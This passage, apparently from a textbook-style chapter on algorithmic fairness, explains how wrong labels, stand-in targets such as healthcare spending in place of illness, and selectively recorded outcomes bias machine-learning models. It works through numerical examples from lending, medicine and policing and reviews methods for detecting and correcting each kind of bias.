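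How much an image reveals about a patient's demographic group can vary even within one kind of medical image. In *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.3 million microscope slides of tissue from 257,322 patients. Averaged over organs, their models predicted sex with an AUC of 0.83, age group with 0.73 and self-reported race with 0.66. The AUC for sex was 0.97 in stomach tissue but 0.59 in the pancreas. The same labelling fault could therefore create a gap between men and women in one organ, but harm both in another, where the harm would be harder to see. Chen and colleagues point out that a diagnostic model doesn't necessarily use the group information in slides, so the model itself still needs to be tested.

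### Finding the wrong labels

Strong proxies and a wide gap are consistent with label bias but do not prove it. Without an audit sample of better labels, investigators can use several methods to look for label bias or narrow down which labels to check.

One approach compares how well a model ranks each group. Here the AUC is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose that a share *c* of a group's recorded negatives are really positive and that the errors are random. Each mislabelled case is then as likely as not to outrank a recorded positive, so the measured figure drops to

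(1 − *c*) × real AUC + *c* / 2

In the lending example with five bands, 60 of group B's 260 recorded defaulters are actually good borrowers, so *c* is 23%. A true AUC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.73.

Ceccon and colleagues average two differences in how well a model ranks positives above negatives. The first is the AUC within the advantaged group minus the AUC within the disadvantaged group. The second is how reliably the model ranks advantaged positives above disadvantaged negatives, minus how reliably it ranks disadvantaged positives above advantaged negatives. This second difference grows when the model has learned to score the disadvantaged group too low. As they flipped more labels, the average rose in nearly every data set. It stayed fairly flat when they injected other faults.

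The exception was COMPAS, where the measure barely moved. The measure's definition suggests a reason. If a model cannot tell two otherwise similar groups apart, mislabelled positives raise the first difference and lower the second by the same amount, so the average stays at zero. The method is therefore least sensitive when both groups share the harm, and the equal opportunity difference also misses the harm in that case. This can't fully explain the COMPAS result, because the measure did rise in Folktables, where the proxies are about as weak.

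A high value may have other explanations, such as features that are less informative about one group. Ceccon and colleagues concede that the data alone may not be enough to tell faulty records from real group differences, and they give no cut-off for when a value is too high.

A different approach looks for individual suspect examples with influence functions. These estimate how the loss on a test case *k* would change if a training example *j* counted slightly more:

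influence of *j* on *k* = −∇*L*ₖᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*ⱼ

The two gradients ∇*L* describe how the loss on each case changes with the model's parameters, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A positive value means that giving the training example more weight would increase the error on the test case. Examples with wrong labels should therefore have high values for test cases that the model gets wrong.

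Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, first tried using influence functions to find wrong labels in images of handwritten fours and nines, after relabelling 20% of the nines as fours. At a cut-off that flagged only 0.4% of the correctly labelled digits, the method found almost 90% of the mislabelled ones.

The method performed much worse on chest X-rays, where the researchers had flipped 20% of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs. Because the network had 11 million parameters, they computed *H* only for its last layer. Wrong labels still tended to have higher scores, but so did many correct ones. For one misdiagnosed scan they examined closely, three of the ten most harmful training examples had flipped labels, when fewer than two would be expected by chance.

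Both tests flipped the labels of one class, not one demographic group, so they do not show how well the method finds label bias between groups. The method can also miss biased labels in ordinary records, because it starts from test cases where the model's prediction disagrees with the label. Suppose the test labels have the same fault as the training labels, and a good borrower is listed as a defaulter. If the model rejects that borrower, the rejection counts as correct and the case never enters the analysis.

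Someone who doubts a particular decision can ask whether it would change if a few suspect training labels were different. Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, search for such labels, flip them and retrain the model. They cannot try every combination, since there are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose ten labels from 10,000.

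One method searches for a small set of training labels that would change the classifier's decision about a person if they were flipped. It uses linear regression as a shortcut, because the regression's prediction for a person is a weighted sum of all the training labels, and flipping the labels with the largest weights changes it most. The method combines this ranking with another, based on which training examples activate the same parts of the network as the person in question. In tests on more than 1,100 cases from seven data sets, influence functions were slower and less effective for this task. A successful search shows that the decision depends on a handful of labels, but someone still has to check whether those labels are wrong.

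The screen that Parikh and colleagues used on face images can also indicate the direction of the errors. When they shrank half of the women's outlines, it correctly indicated that the outlines were too small. The signal was about half as strong when they shrank all of the women's outlines.

In photographs of skin lesions, the rate of suspected label errors was 27% for darker skin and 14% for lighter skin before the researchers altered any data. The screen for label errors does not show whether this gap comes from the annotators' drawing styles or from images that are harder to label.

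### Whether forcing equal rates undoes the damage

If wrong labels lower a group's true positive rate, one remedy is to require equal true positive rates across groups during training. Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that this can restore the best possible classifier, even though the training algorithm has to measure those rates on the same faulty labels.

In their model, each group has a best rule, and the two rules approve the same share of their groups. For a random share *η* of people in both groups, the true outcome differs from the rule's prediction. These assumptions give the groups equal base rates. The records then list a random share *f* of B's positives as negative. (The full model also allows some members of B to be missing from the data.)

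For example, suppose group A has 2,000 people and group B has 1,000, with *η* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.4. The best rules approve half of each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People whom the best rule approves | 1,000 | 500 |
| Of these, truly positive | 800 | 400 |
| Of these, recorded as positive | 800 | 240 |
| People whom the best rule rejects | 1,000 | 500 |
| Of these, truly positive | 200 | 100 |
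| Of these, recorded as positive | 200 | 60 |

Without a constraint, the algorithm rejects everyone in B. Of the 500 people in B it should approve, 260 are recorded as negative and 240 as positive, so rejecting them all produces 20 fewer errors against the recorded labels. Under the constraint, the algorithm could reject everyone in B only if it also rejected everyone in A. Of the 1,000 people in A it should approve, 800 are recorded as positive, so rejecting them all would add 600 errors. The algorithm therefore keeps the best rule for both groups.

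The best rule also has to pass the test on the faulty labels. It does, because random flips remove the same share of positives on both sides of the boundary. B's measured true positive rate is 240 / 300 = 80%, the same as its real rate of 400 / 500 and the same as A's.

When only labels are wrong, the condition for recovery simplifies to

*r* × *f* < (1 − 2*η*) / (2(1 − *η*))

where *r* is B's share of the population. In the example, the left side is 0.13 and the right side 0.375. If half the population belonged to B and *η* were 0.3, recovery would work only up to *f* = 0.57. Beyond that point the constrained algorithm would reject everyone in both groups.

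Equalized odds, which also requires equal false positive rates, rules out the best classifier, because people it correctly approves count as false positives if they were wrongly labelled negative. In the example, B's measured false positive rate is 260 / 700 = 37%, compared with 20% in A.

Giving B's recorded positives more weight also works when only labels are wrong. A weight of 2.33 raises B's recorded base rate to A's 50%, and approving the right 500 people then produces fewer weighted errors than rejecting them. The weight comes from assuming that the real base rates are equal, so it would be wrong if they differed.

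Blum and Stangl's main result is that one fairness criterion succeeds under label bias, although their theorem is sometimes cited, for example by Jørgensen and colleagues, as showing that such criteria fail. The result rests on strong assumptions, including unlimited data, random errors and equal base rates. If the groups really differ, even the best classifier may have unequal true positive rates, as in the earlier example of applicants with steady jobs, and forcing the rates to be equal would move the model away from that classifier. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extended the result to arbitrary data distributions, but only if the best available classifier satisfies the constraint and is robust.

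Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, reached a much less favourable result by letting errors run in both directions. Suppose that two groups are identical, half of each is truly positive, and the records reverse 30% of all labels in one of them. Only 70% of that group's recorded positives are then real. If a model treats both groups alike, its measured true positive rate in the mislabelled group is

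0.7 × true positive rate + 0.3 × false positive rate

This equals the true positive rate in the clean group only if the true and false positive rates are equal. Such a model approves positives and negatives at the same rate, so it is useless for telling them apart.

They saw a milder version of this in the Adult dataset after reversing 30% of women's labels. Requiring equal true positive rates narrowed the gap from 4.7 to 1.8 points, but the false positive rate rose from 47% to 84% for men and from 53% to 78% for women. Accuracy for men, whose labels were correct, fell from 80% to 73%.

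The results differ from earlier ones because of the direction of the label errors. If true positives are missing at random, the remaining recorded positives are still genuine, whereas errors in both directions also record some true negatives as positive. The paper attributes the difference to noise that varies by group, but the errors in Blum and Stangl's model also affect only one group.

According to another theorem in the same paper, equalized odds on noisy labels guarantees unequal rates on the true labels. The theorem relies on the doubtful assumption that a model's prediction is related to the true label only through the recorded one. In the example with 2,000 and 1,000 people, the resulting formula gives B a true positive rate of 63%, but the actual rate is 80%.

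Before requiring equal rates, a developer needs to know whether positives are missing from the labels or falsely recorded. The requirement may help if positives in one group went unrecorded at random and the groups' real base rates are similar. If some recorded positives are false, it can harm everyone.

The choice of fairness method matters even when the label errors all run in one direction. In *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023) tested nine fairness methods on four real data sets and one synthetic one. They flipped up to 90% of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative, and in separate runs deleted some of the group's members. As the bias grew, many of the methods became less accurate and less fair, and plain logistic regression was often fairer than they were.

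Three methods that reweight training examples (reweighing, adaptive reweighing and exponentiated gradient) gave results that changed little as bias increased, though a method can be stable in this sense and still have a large gap throughout. This stability broadly agrees with the theory, but the guarantee that Sharma and colleagues prove for reweighing covers missing examples, not flipped labels.

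In a segmentation experiment, Parikh and colleagues shrank half of the women's outlines and tested a training penalty for unequal error rates, measured against the faulty outlines. The penalty made little difference to the real gap between men and women, which was 5.5 points without it and 5.7 points with it. On skin lesions, such penalties reduced the gap between lighter and darker skin from 19.6 to about 13 points, but average performance also fell slightly.

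Their own method uses the group information. The model learns a separate outlining style for each group during training, then applies the style of the group with the better labels to everyone when making predictions. This cut the gap to 0.5 points when half of the women's outlines were wrong, and from 21 to about 9 points when all of them were. The developers must know which group has the better labels. When the program instead picked the group with the lower loss early in training, the gaps were 4.2 and 16.1 points. A group can also have a low loss only because its images are easier.

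## Labels that record a stand-in for the real target

An accurately recorded label can still mislead if it measures a stand-in for the real target. Suppose a health system wants to offer extra nursing support to its sickest patients. It has no direct measure of sickness, so it trains a model to predict next year's spending, which its billing department records accurately. The target is need for care, and spending is the stand-in. If the same illness leads to less spending in one group, even a model that predicts spending perfectly will rank its members too low.

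Suppose each chronic condition costs $2,500 a year in group A but $2,000 in group B, where people see specialists less often. The programme admits anyone with predicted spending of at least $10,000.

| Chronic conditions | Patients in each group | Spending per patient in A | Spending per patient in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | $7,500 | $6,000 |
| 4 | 30 | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| 5 | 20 | $12,500 | $10,000 |
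| 6 | 10 | $15,000 | $12,000 |

Patients in group A qualify with four conditions, while patients in group B need five. If everyone with four or more conditions needs the support, then 60 people in each group need it, and the programme admits all 60 in A but only 30 in B. The equal opportunity difference is 50 percentage points. But an auditor who uses spending as the true label will report a difference of zero, because the model selected every high spender in both groups.

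Rechecking the bills would reveal no errors, whereas someone could recheck files to correct false entries left by clerks' mistakes or a manager's prejudice. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that using a stand-in as the label is a distinct source of bias and harder to detect than others.

Stand-ins are common outside medicine too. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of an employer that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, this label puts them at a disadvantage even when they do the job better.

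### Spending in place of illness

The best-documented case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for care management programmes, which provide extra appointments and dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied the algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, with access to its inputs, scores and label, which outside researchers seldom get.

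The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and past costs, to predict each patient's total medical spending the following year. It did not use race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

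The sample consisted of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients, all insured, at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The researchers compared spending, and then illness, between Black and White patients with the same scores.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Spending in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
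| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The scores predicted spending about equally well for Black and white patients, so the algorithm passed the usual check for bias. Yet at the cut-off for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Laboratory results and vital signs showed that Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

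The two findings fit together because less was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific illnesses. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. Their data cannot show how much each one contributes.

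To estimate how this affected access, the researchers simulated a different selection. They compared the White patient just above the cut-off with the Black patient just below it, swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, the Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% is a benchmark, not a retrained model's result, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a real algorithm would have to predict.

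In a separate experiment, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models, each with a different label, on a random two-thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. The models otherwise used the same method, and none used race. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label used in training | Share of all spending | Share of all avoidable spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the selected patients |
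|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share, from 14.1% to 26.7%, with standard errors of about 0.3 points. Because the patients, features and training method stayed the same, the label must account for the change. A shortage of Black patients in the data would not explain the change well, since the original algorithm predicted their spending well.

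The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the manufacturer kept its sample, predictors and training process but replaced the label with an index of health and spending, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

The replication partly addresses the concern about relying on one hospital, but it still covers only one company's product, so it can't show how often stand-ins cause disparities in other systems or how large those disparities are. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues report finding biased algorithms throughout the health-care system in their work with dozens of organisations, but organisations that ask for help with algorithmic bias may not be typical.

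The count of chronic conditions is also a stand-in, because it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients see doctors less often, the count probably misses more of their illness and understates the real gap. Need is itself a stand-in for how much a patient would benefit from the programme. Health systems assume that the sickest patients will benefit most, but the study did not test that assumption.

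Predicting spending also made some sense, since one aim of the programme was to save money. The model trained on spending captured 16.5% of total spending, compared with 12.1% for the model trained on chronic conditions. Neither label can be called wrong until someone decides what the programme is for.

Doctors' discretion corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that drew patients at random within each band of scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

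### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

When a label is a stand-in for the real target, adding a feature that improves predictions of the label can worsen predictions of the target, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) showed in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. A developer who has no better label may therefore predict the target more accurately by leaving some features out. This goes against the usual advice to include every available feature, which assumes that an algorithm can ignore those that don't help.

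One example is a model that predicts arrests as a stand-in for crime. In a hypothetical case, two neighbourhoods have 1,000 people each, and 500 people in each committed an offence last year. Police arrested half of the offenders in the heavily policed neighbourhood and a tenth of those in the other. This year, 60% of last year's offenders and 20% of everyone else commit an offence, and police arrest offenders in each neighbourhood at the same rate as before.

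| Neighbourhood and record | People | Share who offend this year | Predicted chance of arrest, using neighbourhood | Predicted chance of arrest, ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed, arrested last year | 250 | 60% | 30% | 26% |
| Heavily policed, not arrested | 750 | 33% | 17% | 10% |
| Lightly policed, arrested last year | 50 | 60% | 6% | 26% |
| Lightly policed, not arrested | 950 | 39% | 4% | 10% |

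Among people without an arrest, those in the heavily policed neighbourhood are less likely to offend, because police there catch more offenders and a clean record is therefore better evidence of innocence. But they are about four times as likely to be arrested. A model that uses the neighbourhood therefore ranks them above people from the other neighbourhood who were arrested last year, although the people with arrests are almost twice as likely to offend. The simpler model, which ignores the neighbourhood, predicts arrests less accurately but correctly ranks everyone with an arrest above everyone without one.

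Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turned this into a general condition. Let *Z* be the extra feature and *X* the features already in the model, and suppose that the model is linear in *Z* and gives it the weight *c*. Their theorem then implies that adding *Z* changes the mean squared error on the target by

*c* × [Cov(label, *Z* | *X*) − 2 Cov(target, *Z* | *X*)]

where each covariance is an average over people with the same *X*. The weight *c* always has the same sign as the first covariance. If the second has the opposite sign, or is zero, the whole expression is positive and the feature makes predictions of the target worse. It can also do harm when the signs agree, if the covariance with the target is less than half the covariance with the label.

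In their own version of the arrest example, every variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, gives the equations for each year:

behaviour = *β* × policing + other causes

arrests = 0.4 × policing + 0.4 × behaviour + chance

The other causes of behaviour persist between years, with a covariance of 0.4. Suppose *β* is zero, so the neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour. Among people with the same past arrests, policing then has a covariance of 0.31 with future arrests and −0.06 with future behaviour. A model that includes policing gives it a weight of 0.37. This raises the error on behaviour by 0.37 × (0.31 + 2 × 0.06) ≈ 0.16, from 0.98 to 1.14, which is worse than the 1.00 from predicting the average for everyone. The error on arrests, the only error a developer can see, falls from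 0.95 to 0.84. Leaving policing out gives a lower error on behaviour until *β* reaches about 0.38.

With real data, the second covariance is usually unknown, because nobody observes the target. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used records of 25,918 felony arrests in one American county, including later rearrests, but had to simulate who really reoffended. When they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than others with the same age and record, leaving out location improved predictions of simulated reoffending. When they assumed a strong enough relation in the other direction, including location gave better predictions. Choosing between these assumptions requires evidence about policing and crime from outside the arrest records.

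The care management data contain a closer measure of the target, the number of chronic diseases a patient has in the following year. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the version of the data that Obermeyer's team had released, in which synthetic records imitate the real ones to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict spending, one with all 150 available predictors and one with only the 128 that describe current health, leaving out past spending and demographic variables. The researchers counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of these patients and selected more Black patients.

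This suggests that a developer can reduce the harm from a poor label without replacing it. But the experiment removed both race and past spending from the larger model's predictors, and the commercial algorithm did not use race. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much removing past spending alone would have improved the commercial algorithm.

### Asking patients instead of radiologists

An expert's judgment can also be a stand-in for the real target. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays on a five-point scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. This seems to suggest that the extra pain comes from something outside the knee, such as stress, but the grade could also be missing painful damage in the knee.

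Two members of the care management team and three other researchers tested this in a 2021 study. They trained a neural network on 25,049 knee X-rays to predict the pain that patients themselves reported and, as a secondary task, the radiologists' findings. They then tested the network on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 other patients. On a pain scale from 0 to 100, Black patients scored 10.6 points worse than the rest.

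| | Gap in pain that remains | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| Without adjusting for severity | 10.6 points | – |
| Adjusting for the radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Adjusting for the network's score | 6.1 points | 43% |

The network also predicted pain better than the grade did within racial groups, so it was not just recognising race in the image and predicting more pain for Black patients. Much of the unexplained pain therefore seems to have a visible cause in the knee, although the researchers could not identify which features of the X-ray the network used.

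The change could affect treatment. The researchers counted knees with both severe pain and severe arthritis as potentially eligible for surgery. When they replaced the grade with the network's score, while classing the same number of knees as severe, the share of Black patients' knees that counted as eligible rose from 11% to 22%. Nobody has shown from these data that the additional patients would benefit from an operation.

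This comparison isolates the effect of the label less well than the spending experiment does, because it replaced the human reader with a network as well as replacing the grade with reported pain. The network's advantage did not come only from its finer scale, since it persisted when the researchers sorted its scores into five groups of the same sizes as the grades. Training on pain reports helped even without Black patients in the training data, and including Black patients helped further. A network trained without any Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, while networks trained on equally large but diverse samples explained 4.9 times as much on average.

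### Choosing among labels with a small sample

Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, propose a measure called AEquity, intended to help developers compare candidate labels before collecting a full data set. It uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its inputs and then reconstruct them.

For each label, the method takes the people in one risk category, such as those with high predicted spending, and separates them by group. It trains the autoencoder on increasing numbers of people from each group, fits a curve to the reconstruction error and calculates how sharply the curve bends. The result is an estimate, on a logarithmic scale, of how many examples the autoencoder needs to learn the group. If the estimates for two groups differ, the label has probably put different kinds of people in the same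 category.

Gulamali and colleagues tried this on 1,024 patients from the care management data (3% of the total), half of them Black and half White. Among high-risk patients, the estimates for the two groups differed by 0.47 (95% interval 0.36 to 0.52) when the label was total spending, equivalent to a factor of about 1.4 in the number of examples. When the label was chronic conditions, the interval was −0.04 to 0.16, so the difference was compatible with zero. Among low-risk patients, the estimates differed with all three labels, but least with chronic conditions.

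AEquity thus picked the label that Obermeyer and colleagues had favoured, using data from far fewer patients, but this was a test with a known answer. AEquity measures whether the people a label groups together are about equally hard for a model to learn, not what they need, so a label could score well while having little to do with the target. Two groups may also differ for real medical reasons.

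In a second application, to a national health survey, AEquity favoured death within five years as the label over death within one year, because the difference between Black and White participants was smaller (0.60 compared with 1.00). But a programme meant to prevent imminent deaths would still need the one-year label. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot identify the cause of a difference unless the data contain information about it, and that someone must still obtain a better label to replace a distorted one. AEquity is most useful for deciding which labels to examine first.

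### Testing a suspected stand-in

An investigator who suspects that a label is a poor stand-in can follow the same path as the care management study.

1. **Find a closer measure of the target.** Write down what the decision is supposed to achieve, then look for a measure that depends less on how institutions treat each group. Laboratory results are better than bills for this reason. A sample is enough at this stage, provided that it includes people whom the model ranked low.

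2. **Compare groups at equal scores.** Do this first for the label and then for the closer measure. If people with the same score have the same average spending but different average illness, spending must relate to illness differently in the two groups. If spending differs too, the model also predicts its own label unequally, and the features, the sample or the algorithm may share the blame. Suppose the number of conditions at a given score has a standard deviation of 2.5. With 200 patients per group, the difference in averages has a standard error of 0.25, enough to detect a gap of one condition.

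3. **Retrain with the closer measure as the label.** Keep the people, features and algorithm the same, and repeat the training with several random seeds. An outsider who cannot retrain the vendor's model can train new models on the same kind of data, one with the old label and one with the new, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

4. **Compare who is selected.** Hold the number of places fixed, and report each group's share of them along with how much of the old label and of the closer measure each model captures. The second part shows what the change costs.

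In the example at the start of this section, the second step would show that patients with predicted spending of $10,000 have four conditions in A and five in B. If the model were retrained to predict the number of conditions, a programme with the same 90 places would first admit the 60 patients with five or six conditions, 30 from each group. The other 30 places would go to patients with four conditions, about 15 from each group if chosen at random. Each group would then have about 45 places, instead of 60 for A and 30 for B.

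If the closer measure exists only for a small sample, there may be too little data to train a new model. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues point out that a developer can still use the measure to choose features, by checking which version of the existing model predicts the target better. When no closer measure exists, they recommend simulating the target under a range of plausible assumptions and checking whether the choice of features depends on those assumptions.

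## Who enters the data and whose outcomes are recorded

A model can make wrong predictions even when every label is correct and measures the right thing, because the people with labels may differ from the people the model will be used on. Police records of street stops, for example, leave out everyone officers did not stop, which is sampling bias. A bank keeps the loan applications it refused, but it never learns whether those applicants would have repaid. Its data have *selective labels*, meaning that an earlier decision determined whose outcomes were recorded.

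Kallus and Zhou (2018) point out in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* that courts learn whether a defendant flees only if a judge releases him, and that child welfare agencies train risk models on the cases that caseworkers chose to take up. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples in diagnostic testing, hiring, financial auditing and wildlife conservation.

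A model trained on discriminatory decisions may repeat the discrimination, or it may favour the group that was discriminated against. Which of these happens depends largely on whether the earlier decision-makers had information that is missing from the data.

Suppose a lender accepted half of the low-income applicants in group A and a tenth of those in group B, choosing among them at random. In each group, the accepted low-income applicants repay as often as all low-income applicants would, so a model can learn the right scores from them. Having fewer examples from B is a separate problem. The model also learns nothing about kinds of applicants the lender never accepted. Statisticians call the rejected applicants' outcomes *missing at random* because the lender's decisions depended only on recorded features and chance.

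Outcomes are *missing not at random* if the decisions also depended on an unrecorded factor related to repayment. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of bank staff who reject an applicant with a good credit score because of a court judgment that is not in the data. The accepted applicants are then more likely to repay than their recorded features suggest.

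### How prejudiced searches can make a group look safer

Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, model police officers who decide whom to search for contraband. An officer judges each person's chance *p* of carrying some, and searches

- a member of group A if *p* ≥ *c*
- a member of group B if *p* ≥ *c* − *τ*

Here *c* is the cost of a search, on a scale where finding contraband is worth 1, and *τ* is the extra value that a prejudiced officer places on searching someone from B. The officer bases *p* on recorded features, such as age, place and time, and on unrecorded ones, such as the person's behavior. A data scientist later receives the recorded features, the group and the result of each search.

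Take people from B with the same recorded features, and let *m* be the share of them who really carry contraband. The officer's estimate for each person is *m* + *d*, where *d* reflects the unrecorded behaviour and averages zero over all of them. The officer searches those with *d* ≥ *c* − *τ* − *m*. A model trained on the searched people therefore learns

score = *m* + average of *d* among the people searched

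Officers chose these people for their high *d*, so the score is too high. As *τ* rises, the officers also search people with lower *d*, so the average *d* of those searched falls and the score drops towards *m*. Once *τ* reaches *c*, they search everyone in B and the score is exactly *m*. Scores for A stay the same throughout. The more prejudiced the officers are against B, the lower the risk score the model gives B, which Rambachan and Roth call *bias reversal*.

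For example, suppose half of each group looks suspicious. Of those who do, 40% carry contraband, compared with 10% of the rest, so the real rate is 25% in both groups. With *c* = 0.3 and *τ* = 0.25, officers search members of A only if they look suspicious, but search everyone in B. The files record each person's group but not whether they looked suspicious.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
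| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Searched | 500 | 1,000 |
| Found with contraband | 200 | 250 |
| **Score when the model learns from searched people whether they carried contraband** | 200 / 500 = 40% | 250 / 1,000 = 25% |
| **Score when it learns from everyone whether officers searched them** | 500 / 1,000 = 50% | 1,000 / 1,000 = 100% |
| **Score when it learns from everyone, with unsearched people coded as innocent** | 200 / 1,000 = 20% | 250 / 1,000 = 25% |

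Unprejudiced officers would have searched only the suspicious half of B, and a model trained on the people searched would have scored B at 40%, the same as A. Because prejudiced officers also searched less suspicious people in B, the model scores B at 25%. A department that used the model to search everyone scoring above 30% would search all of A and nobody in B. The model is wrong about A, whose members carry contraband no more often than B's, and searching them does not make up for the earlier searches of B.

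The other two training choices produce *bias inheritance*, meaning that the model scores B higher the more prejudiced the officers are. One is to train the model to predict searches, which teaches it to imitate the officers. Rambachan and Roth note that developers of hiring algorithms similarly often use past human decisions as the label. The other is to code unsearched people as innocent, a practice like treating untested patients as healthy, which is common in some medical applications. This leaves out the contraband that officers missed in A but none in B, where everyone was searched. Both choices let the officers' prejudice distort the label, whereas in the reversal case it affects only who is in the sample.

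Prejudice against a group can also raise its scores in a trained model, when fewer of its members are labeled as a result. Suppose half the applicants in each of two groups, A and B, interview well, and 80% of those would do the job well, compared with 50% of the others. A prejudiced manager hires everyone from A but only the good interviewees from B. If nobody records the interview results, a model trained on the performance of the people hired will score A at 65% and B at 80%. Likewise, a manager who set a lower bar for B to help its members would lower their scores in the next model.

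*Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (Jin, 2022) compares two models trained on data from prejudiced hiring, looking only at applicants from the disadvantaged group. The model that predicts the performance of people hired reverses the bias, while the model that predicts who gets hired inherits it. The performance model is more profitable up to a certain level of prejudice in the old decisions, and the hiring model is more profitable beyond that level. A likely reason is that a very prejudiced manager hires only exceptional people from the group, so a model trained on their performance overrates the group's other applicants. The more profitable model may therefore not be the fairer one.

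Rambachan and Roth tested their predictions on records from New York's Stop, Question and Frisk programme, which cover more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013. They used some of the searches of Black and non-Hispanic white people to build a formula that estimated the chance of finding contraband, partly from the officer's stated reason for the stop. In the remaining searches, they kept the results only for people above a cut-off and treated the others as if officers had never searched them. They lowered the cut-off for Black people and raised it for white people, always keeping half of the results, which increased the Black share of the kept searches from 80% to 95%. They then trained models without the stated reasons, which represented information that police files usually omit.

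As the simulated prejudice grew, the model trained on the results of the remaining searches placed fewer Black people in the riskier half of the population. Models that predicted who would be searched, or counted unsearched people as innocent, placed more Black people in that half. The experiment confirms the mechanism in realistic data, but everyone in it had really been searched, so it does not show whether the actual prejudice of New York's police would raise or lower a model's estimates of Black people's risk.

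### When the reversal fails

Bias reversal requires outcomes to be recorded correctly. False reports add label bias to the selection bias. If officers falsely report contraband on 20% of the innocent people in B, they add 150 false finds to the 250 real ones. The score for B rises from 25% to 40%, which cancels the reversal, and more false reports would make B look worse than A.

The model also assumes that officers rank people within each group sensibly but set different thresholds for different groups out of prejudice. Random errors in their estimates do not overturn the result if the errors have a suitable distribution and are unrelated to who really carries contraband. But Rambachan and Roth warn that stereotypes, or judgments that are less reliable for one group, may lead to different conclusions. In the hiring example, suppose the manager is not prejudiced but can't tell how well applicants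 from B interviewed. He hires the better half of A and a random half of B. The trained model will score A at 80% and B at 65%, although the two groups are equally able.

If the files recorded everything that officers saw, there would be no reversal. In the search example, the model would learn that 40% of suspicious people in either group carry contraband, and that 10% of unsuspicious people in B do. It would have no data on unsuspicious people in A, so it would have to extrapolate from those in B.

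Leaving group membership out of the model can also change the result. With no other features, the model in the example would give everyone a score of 450 / 1,500 = 30%. The reversal is unaffected if other features reveal the group completely, but if they reveal it only partly, the effect can go in either direction. For example, the extra people whom prejudiced officers search in B may live in neighbourhoods where most residents belong to A. Adding them to the data would then mainly lower the scores of people in A.

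### Equalising error rates on selected data

Selection can also mislead developers whose model produces correct scores. Kallus and Zhou studied what happens when developers equalize a model's true positive rates across groups but measure those rates only on people whom an earlier decision let into the data.

Suppose groups A and B each have 200 applicants who would repay a loan, 100 with high scores and 100 with medium scores. In the past, the lender approved all of them in A, but only a quarter of those with medium scores in B. It now plans to approve only people with high scores.

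| Applicants who would repay | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score, with a recorded outcome | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Medium score, with a recorded outcome | 100 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| Measured true positive rate | 100 / 200 = 50% | 100 / 125 = 80% |
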